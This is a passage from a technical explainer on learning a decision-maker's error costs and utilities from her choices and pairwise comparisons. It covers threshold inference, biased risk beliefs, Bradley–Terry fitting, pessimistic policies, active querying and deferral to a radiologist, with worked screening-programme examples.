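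With uncertain cases, the observer can pick any threshold that separates the patients the expert flagged from those she sent home. The estimate is within ε of t if the sample includes at least one patient less than ε above t and one less than ε below it. Let p be a lower bound on the density of patients near the threshold, so that each of these two windows holds at least a share pε of all patients. The chance that m random patients all miss one window is at most (1 − pε)^m, which is less than e^(−mpε). Making this at most δ/2 for each window gives

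m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε),

and the estimate is then within ε of t with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the invented population of 10,000 people used for the classifier comparisons, the density just above 0.2 is about 0.03. By this formula, finding the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 2,460 decisions, and finding it to within 0.01 takes about 12,300. The formula requires this many decisions because only about 60 of the 10,000 people have a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

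The informative patients are probably also the hardest for the doctor to decide on. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge this trade-off, since earlier work on active preference learning recommended questions that people find easy to answer.

### Experts who overlook information

Real doctors miss things. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that the expert chooses the best rule for her costs from a limited set, such as the rules that ignore a particular blood marker. Here is a doctor who looks only at the scan, with equal numbers of patients in each row:

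| Scan | Marker | Case probability | Probability from scan alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | high | 0.35 | 0.225 | yes |
| Suspicious | low | 0.10 | 0.225 | yes |
| Unclear | high | 0.30 | 0.17 | no |
| Unclear | low | 0.04 | 0.17 | no |

No threshold on the full case probability fits these decisions, because she flags patients at 0.10 and sends others home at 0.30. Her decisions do fit a threshold on the probability from the scan alone. That threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.225, which puts her cost ratio between 3.4 and 4.9. An observer who knows what she ignores can therefore still recover her costs. The formula for m stays the same, except that p is now the density of the probabilities she uses. The only extra condition is that a change in costs can add patients to the group that the best rule flags or remove some, but not both. Rules based on a fixed subset of the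 features always satisfy this condition.

If the observer doesn't know which features the doctor ignores, she has to search for a set of features and a threshold that together reproduce the decisions. The number of decisions that guarantees success then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this growth rate is unavoidable for some problems. The number also grows with the flexibility of the candidate rules, but if the doctor relies on only s of d features, it rises roughly in proportion to s log d. Adding irrelevant measurements to the patient records therefore increases it only slightly.

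This search can fail completely. Laidlaw and Russell construct a population with two measurements that are always either both positive or both negative. One doctor looks only at the first measurement and has a threshold of 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has a threshold of 0.6. The first considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second considers the reverse. Yet both flag exactly the patients with positive values, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any number of decisions. The theorem excludes such cases with a smoothness condition. Roughly, a small change in the doctor's costs must not suddenly make her rule much easier to distinguish from the rules of a doctor who uses other features.

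Assuming that the expert is nearly optimal isn't enough to infer the costs. When few patients are close to the threshold, a doctor with the wrong threshold loses very little, so the same decisions can be nearly optimal for quite different costs. Laidlaw and Russell's theorems cover doctors who ignore evidence or weigh it badly, but only if they then place the threshold exactly where it is best for their costs. The theorems don't cover a doctor who overestimates everyone's risk, because she puts the threshold in the wrong place.

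### Choosing the next patient

Waiting for close calls wastes most of the expert's decisions, so *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) lets the machine choose the patients. The paper describes a game between an expert and a machine in which only the expert knows her threshold. In each round, the machine chooses a probability and shows her a patient with that probability. She says yes or no, and the machine updates its beliefs about her threshold. Both players receive the same reward, which is higher the closer the machine's final estimate is to her threshold.

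If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the best strategy for the pair is simple. The expert decides each case honestly, and the machine always shows a patient in the middle of the remaining range. For the head of the screening programme, whose threshold is 0.2, the game goes like this:

| Patient shown | Decision | Remaining range of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
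| 0.25 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | no | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.188 | no | 0.188 to 0.25 |
| 0.219 | yes | 0.188 to 0.219 |

Five decisions give the same interval as the 20 classifier comparisons in the earlier search, although five well-chosen error tables could also have given that interval if her metric is linear.

Asking in the middle is best because it leaves the shortest remaining range on average. If the remaining range has length 1 and the machine asks at a point τ, the expected length afterwards is τ² + (1 − τ)², which is 0.5 in the middle and 0.68 at τ = 0.2. With random patients, the chance that the next one falls inside the remaining range shrinks as the range does, so each further gain takes longer. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of answers m when the machine chooses the patients, but only like 1/m when they are random. Under the earlier assumptions, the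 error is guaranteed to be below 0.05 after four chosen patients and below 0.01 after six.

These savings are in the number of answers needed from the expert, but a hospital with thousands of past decisions on file can analyse them without taking up any more of a doctor's time. Either way, it needs a calibrated model to tell which patients have a probability of 0.219.

### Doctors who waver or disagree

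One mistaken answer would permanently confine this search to the wrong half. Robertson and colleagues therefore use probabilistic bisection, which shifts weight toward the half that an answer indicates without discarding the other. Suppose the machine assumes that each answer is correct with probability 75%, and the expert flags the patient at 0.5. The probability that her threshold is below 0.5 rises from 50% to 75%, and the machine next asks about the patient at the new median, 0.33, instead of the one at 0.25. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the weights for the two halves, which contradicts the paper's explanation of what a "yes" implies.) If the expert's accuracy exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount for every patient, the error still shrinks exponentially.

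Doctors are unlikely to be equally accurate on every patient. Suppose the head's decisions follow the Bradley–Terry model with the costs of 4 and 1. At a probability of 0.22, the expected cost of flagging is only 0.1 lower than that of not flagging, so she flags such a patient 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 1,100 similar patients to be right with 95% probability. Robertson and colleagues handle this by showing the expert similar patients until a statistical test determines which answer is more common. Their guarantee for this version is much weaker, because the error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of answers, rather than exponentially.

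The method requires only that an expert be more likely to flag a patient when the case probability is higher. Robertson and colleagues show that any such expert is equivalent to one who draws a new threshold at random for each patient. For example, a doctor who reverses a quarter of her decisions by accident behaves as if her threshold were 0 a quarter of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and her real threshold half the time. The same description fits a group of doctors with different thresholds and a doctor who lacks some information. Because this description covers all these cases, pooled answers can't distinguish one inconsistent doctor from several who disagree.

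When doctors disagree, a majority vote selects the median threshold. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 0.2, and the first doctor can't lower it by flagging even more patients. Averages differ depending on whether one averages thresholds or cost ratios, a problem the median avoids. For the ten participants in the trial by Ali and colleagues, the median threshold lies between 0.125 and 0.141, and the median ratio lies between the corresponding values of 7 and 6. This doesn't settle whether a hospital should follow its median doctor, since doctors with strong reasons for an unusual threshold count no more than anyone else.

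Robertson and colleagues tested the method on the dataset of 569 breast tumours, with simulated doctors who used random subsets of the 30 features. The table gives the mean error in the threshold over 30 runs:

| Cases shown | Doctor uses 15 features | Doctor uses 25 features | Doctor uses all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| 15 chosen | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| 30 random | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
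| 30 chosen | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.047 |

Choosing the cases cut the error by roughly two thirds or more. Doubling the number of random cases barely helped, perhaps because few tumours in this dataset are borderline. Even the smaller errors matter for the cost ratio, since an error of 0.05 on either side of 0.2 leaves a range of ratios from 3 to 5.7. The study involved no human experts, which Robertson and colleagues list as its main limitation.

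### When the doctor overestimates risk

All these methods assume that the doctor acts on the probability the observer calculates. If the doctor who treats at 0.25 but not at 0.15 judges every patient's odds of illness to be twice what the observer calculates, she sees the two patients as cases of 0.40 and 0.26. Her cost ratio then lies between 1.5 and 2.8, but the observer infers a range that doesn't overlap with it, from 3 to 5.7.

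In general, suppose she multiplies the true odds by b. She flags a patient when b × η / (1 − η) is at least C_FP / C_FN, so the observer infers a ratio of

b × C_FN / C_FP.

Only this product affects her decisions. All the doctors in the following table flag exactly the same patients, namely those with a true probability of at least 0.2:

| Multiplies the odds by | Her actual cost ratio | Threshold in her own probabilities | Inferred cost ratio |
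|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 |

More decisions or a better choice of patients can't distinguish the four doctors. Cooperative inverse decision theory would find the threshold of 0.2 after a handful of cases and still give a ratio of 4 for all of them.

A programme meant to serve its doctors' values, and not just copy their decisions, will therefore reproduce their mistakes. The doctor in the third row would want a threshold of 0.33 if she knew the true risks. In the example population, moving from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower her total cost slightly, from 169 to 160 false alarms per 10,000 people. For the doctor in the last row, moving to 0.5 would lower it from 146 to 115.

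This confounding can also make a doctor appear to discriminate. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating separate thresholds for groups such as insured and uninsured patients, to test whether a doctor weighs errors differently for them. But a doctor who weighs errors the same way for everyone would also have different thresholds if she overestimated the risk in one group.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. Suppose 25% of the patients referred to a clinic are ill, and two radiologists both have a cost ratio of 4. One reads the scans well and flags only the patients whose probability of illness is above 20%. The other can't tell the patients apart, so she gives each of them a 25% probability of illness and flags them all. An observer who assumes that both radiologists see the same thing in the scans will conclude that the second is much more afraid of missing a case.

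Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found this mistake in the standard approach to such data, which attributes all differences between decision makers to preferences. They studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia. According to Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses*, the data covered 4.67 million chest X-rays, and they counted a case as missed if the patient returned within 10 days and then tested positive. Radiologists received patients more or less at random, so differences in their results reflect the radiologists rather than their patients. This helps to separate skill from costs, because a lower threshold alone leads to more diagnoses and fewer misses. A radiologist who makes more diagnoses and also misses more cases must therefore be less skilled. In the working paper, Chan and colleagues (2019) estimated that variation in skill could explain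 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and that less skilled radiologists chose lower thresholds because they considered misses worse than false alarms.

Some mistakes can be detected from the decisions alone, such as when a doctor flags patients with a risk of 0.10 and sends home others with a risk of 0.30. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives conditions under which researchers can detect systematic errors and derives a statistical test. If a doctor doubles everyone's odds, her decisions don't reveal the mistake, because she decides exactly like an accurate doctor with twice her cost ratio. Detecting it requires an assumption about her costs or evidence about her beliefs.

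### Judging patients or judging trade-offs

One might avoid this problem by asking about error counts directly, as in the comparisons of classifiers. Those questions state how many errors of each kind occur, so the expert doesn't have to estimate any risks. However, Laidlaw and Russell, as well as Robertson and colleagues, object that people find it harder to reason about abstract trade-offs than to decide on examples. Both papers call this the description–experience gap and cite Hertwig and Erev's 2009 article on risky choice.

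A radiologist who decides on scans every day plausibly finds this more natural than comparing error tables, but her decisions don't necessarily express her values more accurately. They also reflect her errors about risk, which the tables remove. Neither paper tests the claim on people. Participants in the trial by Ali and colleagues found tables easier than naming a cost ratio, but the trial doesn't settle the matter because they did not decide on individual patients.

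Robertson and colleagues also use the term in a second sense, for the difference between how an expert would normally decide and how she should answer to teach the machine her threshold. If the doctor who doubles the odds learned of her bias, she could answer "no" for patients with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.33, and the machine would learn the right threshold for her costs. This has little practical use, because a doctor who knew her bias that precisely could correct it.

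### Measuring beliefs separately

A better remedy is to ask the expert for her probabilities as well as her decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried this with four language models on four diagnostic tasks. They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision, with deferral as an option. They then fitted the costs that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. These costs correctly predicted 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked about the task in general predicted only 24% to 58%.

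Yamin and colleagues also added random errors to the stated probabilities. Errors of about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. This suggests that careless answers have little effect, because random errors partly cancel out, but it does not test for a bias such as a uniform doubling of the odds, which would not cancel out. A stated probability may also differ from the one used to make the decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with its actions.

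Another option is to show the expert the correct probability before she decides. In the experiments of Yamin and colleagues, this raised the share of decisions explained by the fitted costs to between 90% and 99%, but it also changed the fitted cost ratios substantially. Ratios measured this way may therefore not describe decisions made without the probability. Doctors may also give the displayed probability too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found in an experiment that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions relative to their own information and did not account for the overlap between the two.

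Economists sometimes measure beliefs with bets. Suppose a doctor is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 euros if the patient is ill and a lottery with a 40% chance of paying 100 euros. The probability she assigns to the patient being ill is then 0.4. This inference assumes that the money is worth as much to her when the patient is ill as when the patient is healthy. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) calls such assumptions conceptually awkward and argues that identifying beliefs without them requires more than ordinary choices. There are several proposals for doing so, but none has become standard.

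The screening programme may be able to rely on the assumption that stated probabilities match beliefs if it can check the result. Suppose the head's decisions imply a cost ratio of 4. The programme takes a random sample of past patients with firm diagnoses, hides the diagnoses and asks her for probabilities. Of the 200 patients to whom she assigns a probability of about 0.33, only 20% were ill. Their true odds of illness are 0.25 and her stated odds are 0.5, so b is about 2 (roughly 1.7 to 2.4 for one standard error either way). Her actual cost ratio is therefore about 2.

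The programme can then ask her to choose between a classifier with 10 extra misses and one with 30 extra false alarms. She should accept the misses if her ratio is 2 and the false alarms if it is 4. If she accepts the misses, the correction for her beliefs was probably right. If she accepts the false alarms, she may not act on the probabilities she states, or she may weigh errors in a table differently from errors in patients. Watching her decide on more patients would not show which explanation is right.

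## Learning case-specific utilities and a decision rule

With a single cost ratio, every false alarm counts as equally bad. But a false alarm may lead to a blood test for one patient and to surgery for another whose suspected tumour is hard to reach. If a missed case has a cost of 4, an unnecessary blood test 1 and an unnecessary operation 6, the decision threshold is 0.2 for the first patient and 0.6 for the second. If both have a 0.4 probability of being ill, flagging the first patient has an expected cost of 0.6, and sending that patient home has an expected cost of 1.6. For the second patient, the figures are 3.6 and 1.6. The programme should therefore flag only the first patient, which it cannot do with a common threshold because both have the same probability of being ill.

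Finding a separate cost ratio for every kind of patient would take too many questions. A utility model with a few weights lets answers about some patients guide decisions about others.

### A linear model of utility

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) models the utility of taking action a in case x as θ · φ(x, a), where φ lists features of the case and the action, and θ holds the unknown weights. With two actions, the choice depends only on the difference d(x) = φ(x, yes) − φ(x, no), and the system answers yes when θ · d(x) > 0.

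In the screening programme, let s be 1 if a false alarm would lead to surgery and 0 if it would lead to a blood test. If the programme has calibrated case probabilities η, then

advantage of yes = θ₁ η − θ₂ (1 − η) − θ₃ s (1 − η),

where θ₁ is the cost of a missed case, θ₂ the cost of a needless blood test and θ₃ the extra cost of surgery. Age or other illnesses would add further terms.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert prefers yes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · d(x))). Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make her recorded answers most probable. It minimises

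Σ log(1 + exp(−z_i θ · d(x_i))),

where z_i is 1 if she preferred yes for patient i and −1 if she preferred no. This is logistic regression on the feature differences, without an intercept.

Suppose she answers many questions about three kinds of patient:

| Case probability | A false alarm leads to | She prefers yes | Log-odds | Advantage of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | blood test | 82% | 1.52 | 0.5 θ₁ − 0.5 θ₂ |
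| 0.2 | blood test | 50% | 0 | 0.2 θ₁ − 0.8 θ₂ |
| 0.5 | surgery | 27% | −0.99 | 0.5 θ₁ − 0.5 θ₂ − 0.5 θ₃ |

There are three unknown weights and three kinds of patient, so the best fit makes the last two columns equal, which gives θ₁ = 4.04, θ₂ = 1.01 and θ₃ = 5.02. The programme can now decide about a surgical patient with a case probability of 0.7, although it never asked about one. The advantage of yes is 0.7 × 4.04 − 0.3 × 6.03, or about 1.0, so the programme flags the patient.

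An expert's misjudgments of risk will distort these weights, just as they distort a single inferred cost ratio. Without calibrated probabilities, the programme can use raw measurements as features. The resulting weights can still guide decisions, but they should not be interpreted as costs because they mix risk with harm.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fit. For k weights and n comparisons, the typical error in the fitted utility differences is at most of the order of

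(1/γ) × √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small regularisation term. The factor 1/γ is 2 + e^M + e^(−M), where M is the largest utility difference that the model allows. It is about 5 when M is 1 and about 150 when M is 5, because an expert who almost never wavers reveals little about the size of her preference. "Typical" here means averaged over the pairs that she actually compared. The error can be much larger for other pairs.

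### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues make this distinction precise by giving the learner two goals. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the utilities. The first goal is to predict which of two new options the person truly prefers, and its error is the share of wrong predictions on pairs from the same source as the training pairs. The second is to recover the weights, and its error is the squared distance from the true weights.

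If the answers contain no noise, the first goal is easy. Each answer gives the sign of a weighted sum, so the task is to learn a linear classifier. To reach an error of ε with m weights, a learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to (m + log(1/δ)) / ε, whatever the distribution of the pairs.

Noise makes prediction harder. In the Bradley–Terry model, answers become closer to random as two options become closer in value, so a dataset of near-ties can require a number of comparisons exponential in 1/ε. Ge and colleagues rule out such datasets by assuming that the options spread evenly in all directions without dense clusters, cover the area around the centre and rarely take extreme values. The number of comparisons is then polynomial in m and 1/ε. The negative result is less serious for a decision rule than it looks, because this measure counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal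 options as a full error, even though the choice loses almost no utility.

The second goal can be impossible even without noise. Suppose the programme scores each option from 0 to 1 on how well it guards against a missed cancer and how well it spares the patient unnecessary procedures. In every recorded pair, the second option scores higher on both, for example (0.6, 0.5) against (0.2, 0.3) for the first. Since no weight is negative, everyone prefers the second option. A learner can predict every further answer of this kind, but someone who cares only about missed cancers, with weights (1, 0), would give the same answers as someone who cares only about unnecessary procedures, with weights (0, 1). These weights are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 away from one of them, however many answers the learner has.

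Ge and colleagues point out that noise of a known form can help here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first person would prefer the second option 59.9% of the time and the second person 55.0%. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 1,100 answers. In general, maximum likelihood recovers the weights if the compared pairs vary enough in every direction, but this again works only if the noise model is right.

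The first goal is enough for a decision rule if the training pairs resemble the choices the rule will face. The rule only has to get the sign of θ · d(x) right, so weights that lead to the same action for every patient are equally good. The pairs in the counterexample don't resemble those choices. Flagging a patient guards against a missed cancer but may lead to an unnecessary procedure, and none of the recorded pairs involves that trade-off. The programme needs the weights themselves to update its rule when the consequences of a decision change, such as when a new blood test replaces surgery.

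The programme can remove the obstacle by choosing the questions. Let w be the weight on missed cancers and 1 − w the weight on procedures. The programme can ask whether the head would give up q points on the second score to gain 1 − q points on the first. She accepts when w(1 − q) > (1 − w)q, which simplifies to w > q, so the programme can find w by repeatedly halving the remaining range, as in the search for her threshold. Ge and colleagues extend this binary search to m weights and prove that it needs on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions when answers are noise-free.

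When answers are noisy, their algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If the votes are almost evenly split, the true weights must be close to the boundary that the question tests, so the search in that direction can stop. The total number of questions remains polynomial under the Bradley–Terry model, but halving the tolerance takes about four times as many repetitions, because each answer near a tie is almost a coin toss.

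The algorithm also has to generate the options it asks about. This is easy for trade-offs described in words, but a radiologist cannot judge a scan that exists only as a list of feature values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

### When a good fit leads to a bad decision

A hospital with a fixed file of old comparisons cannot choose its questions. The obvious approach is to fit the weights and take the action with the highest estimated utility. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which this fails no matter how much data there is. In the screening programme, the actions could be the following options for a low-risk patient, where a biopsy has a utility of −1 and a reassuring phone call has a utility of 0.1:

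| Option | True utility |
|---|---|
| Biopsy and call | −0.9 |
| Biopsy only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Call only | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons in the file, all but one are between the first two options, and the last is between "biopsy only" and "neither". Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert prefers the biopsy in that single comparison 27% of the time. When she does, the fitted weight for a biopsy is positive, so the programme recommends one and the patient loses at least 1 unit compared with a call alone. Adding more comparisons between the first two options would not help, since both include a biopsy. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n, and with many comparisons it is about 0.27. Their bound on the fit still holds, because the badly estimated weight affects only one of the n recorded pairs.

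Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each action by a cautious estimate of its utility. For a single case, the score of an action is

θ̂ · (φ(a) − v) − f × √((φ(a) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(a) − v)).

The first term is the fitted advantage over a reference v, and f is the bound on the error of the fit. Σ is the average of d dᵀ over the compared pairs, so the square root is large when the data say little about the difference between the action and the reference. (If Σ has no inverse, one adds a small multiple of the identity matrix.)

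The reference is "neither", which has a score of 0. The penalty for a biopsy stays large because only one comparison bears on it. The penalty for "call only" shrinks like 1/√n, because comparing biopsies with and without a call also measures the value of a call. With enough data, the programme chooses the call. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic rule shrinks like 1/√n in this example. They also show that, in the worst case among problems where the data cover the best actions equally well, no method can improve on their general guarantee by more than a constant factor.

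With only two actions, the reference becomes a default action. If the default is "send home", the programme flags a patient only when the fitted advantage of flagging exceeds the penalty. Zhu and colleagues apply the penalty to the average over all patients, but applying it to each patient separately is simpler and more cautious. Omitting the reference would be a mistake, because a feature that both actions share cancels out of every comparison. Its weight therefore stays unknown, which makes both actions look uncertain even when the data show clearly which is better.

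The choice of default matters where data are scarce. Suppose the file contains thousands of comparisons for patients who would get a blood test, but only one for a patient who would need surgery. If sending surgery patients home is better by 1 unit, a rule that follows the single answer flags them with probability 27%, so its expected loss is 0.27. A pessimistic rule loses nothing if its default is "send home", but loses 1 if its default is "flag". If flagging is better by 1 unit, the "send home" default loses 1 and the "flag" default loses nothing.

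So for two actions, pessimism guarantees that, with high probability, the rule departs from the default only when this is an improvement, though it does not help to find the better action. The guarantee makes current practice a natural default, because the new rule will then rarely do worse than what the hospital already does.

This all assumes that utilities are linear in the features. For non-linear models such as neural networks, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not go to zero as the amount of data grows.

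### Asking only when the answer could change the action

If the expert is still available, the programme can query her about patients its data don't cover. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a learner that receives cases one at a time and decides for each whether to request a comparison. It keeps every model that fits the past answers well enough and finds the best action under each. If the same action is best under all of them, the learner takes it without requesting a comparison.

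Suppose the remaining models have thresholds between 0.18 and 0.22 for blood-test patients and between 0.5 and 0.7 for surgical patients. A blood-test patient with a probability of 0.4 needs no question, since 0.4 is above every model's threshold, but a surgical patient at 0.6 needs one because the models disagree. When Sekhari and colleagues' learner explores, it draws each of the two actions to compare independently and at random. If the only actions are yes and no, it compares an action with itself half the time, so a programme for binary decisions should always compare yes with no.

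Sekhari and colleagues bound both the number of questions and the regret, which here adds up the losses of both compared actions relative to the best one. The bounds depend on the gap Δ, the smallest amount by which the better action wins in any case. For two actions and T patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

regret ≤ min(√(2βT), 4β²D/Δ) and questions ≤ min(T, 8β³D²/Δ²).

β and D measure the complexity of the class of models, and both are roughly k for a linear utility with k weights. The learner does not need to know Δ.

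*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) later improved these bounds for linear utilities to about k²/Δ for regret, counting only one of the two compared actions, and k²/Δ² for questions. The learner asks when its uncertainty about the utility difference exceeds a fixed level, which can be set only if Δ is known. With three weights and a gap of 0.1, the bound on questions falls from 194,400 to 900. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing the two results. The number of actions accounts for a factor of 8 in this 216-fold reduction, and the number of weights accounts for a factor of 27. In tests on language models, a practical version performed as well as the standard method with about half as many human comparisons.

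Small gaps limit how many questions any such method can avoid asking. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret never exceeds about √(2T) must, on some problems, ask about a constant share of all T cases. The gap in these problems is √(2/T), or 0.014 for 10,000 patients. The expert's answers are then so close to coin tosses that the learner needs thousands of them, even though always choosing the worse action would produce a total regret of only about 141 units.

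A screening programme has no fixed gap at all, because the two actions become equally good as η approaches the threshold. Sekhari and colleagues cover this situation by replacing the gap with any chosen value ε and adding a term for the patients whose gap is smaller. For questions, the bound becomes

T_ε² β / 2 + 8β³D² / ε²,

where T_ε is the number of those patients. If case probabilities vary continuously around the threshold, T_ε grows in proportion to Tε. Even the best choice of ε then leaves a bound proportional to T, so the theorem does not promise that the share of patients who need a question will fall over time. It would promise this if patients became rare enough near the threshold. The method may still save questions in practice, since it never asks about patients on whom all plausible models agree.

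Many earlier results are also weakened by a factor κ, the largest reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope. It grows exponentially with the largest utility difference and exceeds 22,000 when two options can differ by 10 units. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, remove κ from the leading term of the regret bound and conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Their algorithm chooses pairs that look good and whose difference is still uncertain, so it does not favor comparing an option with itself early on. However, it uses a fixed set of options instead of a new patient each time, and it needs a comparison from the expert in every round, so it does not reduce the expert's workload.

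A hospital may also have to wait for its answers. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods for choosing between actions case by case assume an immediate reply, and develops versions that allow for delays.

### What the preferred action leaves out

These methods assume that the expert's answers depend only on features that the model also has. A doctor who talks to the patient often knows more. Suppose a group of patients looks identical to the rule, but action A is better by 1 unit for 60% of them and action B is better by 10 units for the other 40%. If the doctor always chooses correctly and the hospital records only her choices, 60% of the records favour A. A rule trained to agree with her as often as possible picks A for the whole group. Yet B is better on average by

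0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

No algorithm can correct this from the recorded choices alone. If the 60% had favoured A by 10 units and the 40% had favoured B by 1, the records would be identical, but A would be better by 5.6 units on average.

A majority vote on diagnoses fails for the same reason. It counts a missed case no more heavily than a false alarm, so it sends home everyone with a case probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

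Inconsistent answers contain some information about magnitudes, but not enough to rely on. The table shows how often a doctor whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose A:

| A better by (60% of patients) | B better by (40% of patients) | Average advantage of B | Answers for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.034 | 49.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 | 43.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 52.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 34 | 60.0% |

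In the second row, the majority favours the right action only because the doctor often errs on the patients with little at stake. In the third row, she errs less often and the majority is wrong. The logistic curve flattens large differences, so an advantage of 10 units counts for little more than an advantage of 5. For very small differences the curve is almost straight, and the majority agrees with the average utility. But the answers in the first row are so evenly split that the programme would need about 9,400 of them for a 95% chance of getting the right majority.

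Recording only the preferred action does no harm if the rule can distinguish the two kinds of patient. It then gives A to the 60% and B to the 40%, which is better by 0.6 units per patient than giving everyone B. One extra feature, such as whether the follow-up involves surgery, may be enough to distinguish them. There is also no harm if the stakes are similar for both kinds of patient. With a 60–40 split and perfectly consistent answers, the majority's preferred action is best for the group as long as the average advantage of B among those who need it is less than 1.5 times the average advantage of A among the others. Finally, there is no harm if the doctor sees only the features the rule uses, because she then has to weigh the stakes for the whole group herself and her choice already reflects them.

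Otherwise, the programme has to learn the magnitudes. It can record everything the doctor knew about the training patients, use those features to fit utilities, and then average the utilities over patients whom the final rule can't distinguish. Consistent choices about one patient at a time may not determine the magnitudes, so some questions should compare mistakes across patients, such as operating needlessly on one patient and missing a cancer in another. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons between different cases.

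The questions can also involve chances. In the 60–40 example, the doctor should consider a guaranteed mistake on a patient of the first kind as bad as a one-in-ten chance of a mistake on a patient of the second kind. That answer gives patients of the second kind ten times the weight in training. For every 100 patients, choosing A then loses 400 units and choosing B loses 60, so the trained rule picks B.

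## Learning when to defer from comparisons

Given how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, a programme can decide which patients to flag and which to send home. If it can also refer patients to a radiologist, the same ratio helps determine which patients are worth the radiologist's time.

### How error costs move the deferral range

Suppose the radiologist misses 10% of ill patients and flags 10% of healthy ones, and the fee is 0.05. A missed case costs 4 and a false alarm 1. For a patient with case probability η,

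expected cost of deferring = 0.1 × 4η + 0.1 × (1 − η) + 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.3η.

Sending the patient home has a loss of 4η, so deferring has a lower loss when 0.15 + 0.3η < 4η, or η > 0.04. Flagging the patient automatically has a loss of 1 − η, so deferring has a lower loss when 0.15 + 0.3η < 1 − η, or η < 0.65. The programme should therefore defer every patient whose η is between about 0.04 and 0.65.

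If both errors have a loss of 1, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15 whatever the probability of illness, and it is the best choice between 0.15 and 0.85. A programme that used this range when a miss has a loss of 4 would make mistakes at both ends of it. It would send home a patient at 0.10, with an expected loss of 0.40 instead of 0.18 for deferring, and defer a patient at 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.375 instead of 0.25 for flagging. The upper end falls as the loss from a miss rises, because the radiologist misses one ill patient in ten and automatic flagging misses none.

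For an expert with miss rate a and false positive rate b, the two ends are

lower end = (b × C_FP + fee) / ((1 − a) × C_FN + b × C_FP),

upper end = ((1 − b) × C_FP − fee) / ((1 − b) × C_FP + a × C_FN).

In the example, the ends meet at the decision threshold of 0.2 when the fee reaches 0.64. At any higher fee, nobody should see the radiologist.

The range also depends on her error rates. If both doubled to 20% by the end of a shift, the range would shrink to between 0.07 and 0.47. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most deferral methods treat experts' error rates as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change them over time, so they give the rejector the expert's recent record as an additional input. New comparisons of errors would not help with this drift, since her values have not changed.

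### Finding the fee by comparing systems

The head of the programme may find it hard to say what fraction of a false alarm a consultation is worth. She can choose between whole systems instead. Here are three that raise the same number of false alarms among 10,000 patients:

| System | Deferrals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 25 |
| B | 1,100 | 15 |
| C | 1,600 | 15 |

If she prefers B to A, she accepts 500 more deferrals to avoid 10 misses, so 500 × fee < 10 × 4 and the fee is below 0.08. If she prefers A to C, she refuses 1,000 more deferrals for the same benefit, so the fee is above 0.04. If the option with more deferrals also raises more false alarms, we add the extra false alarms to the deferral side of the inequality. For example, if B also raised 20 more false alarms than A, preferring B would imply that 500 × fee + 20 < 40, so the fee would be below 0.04.

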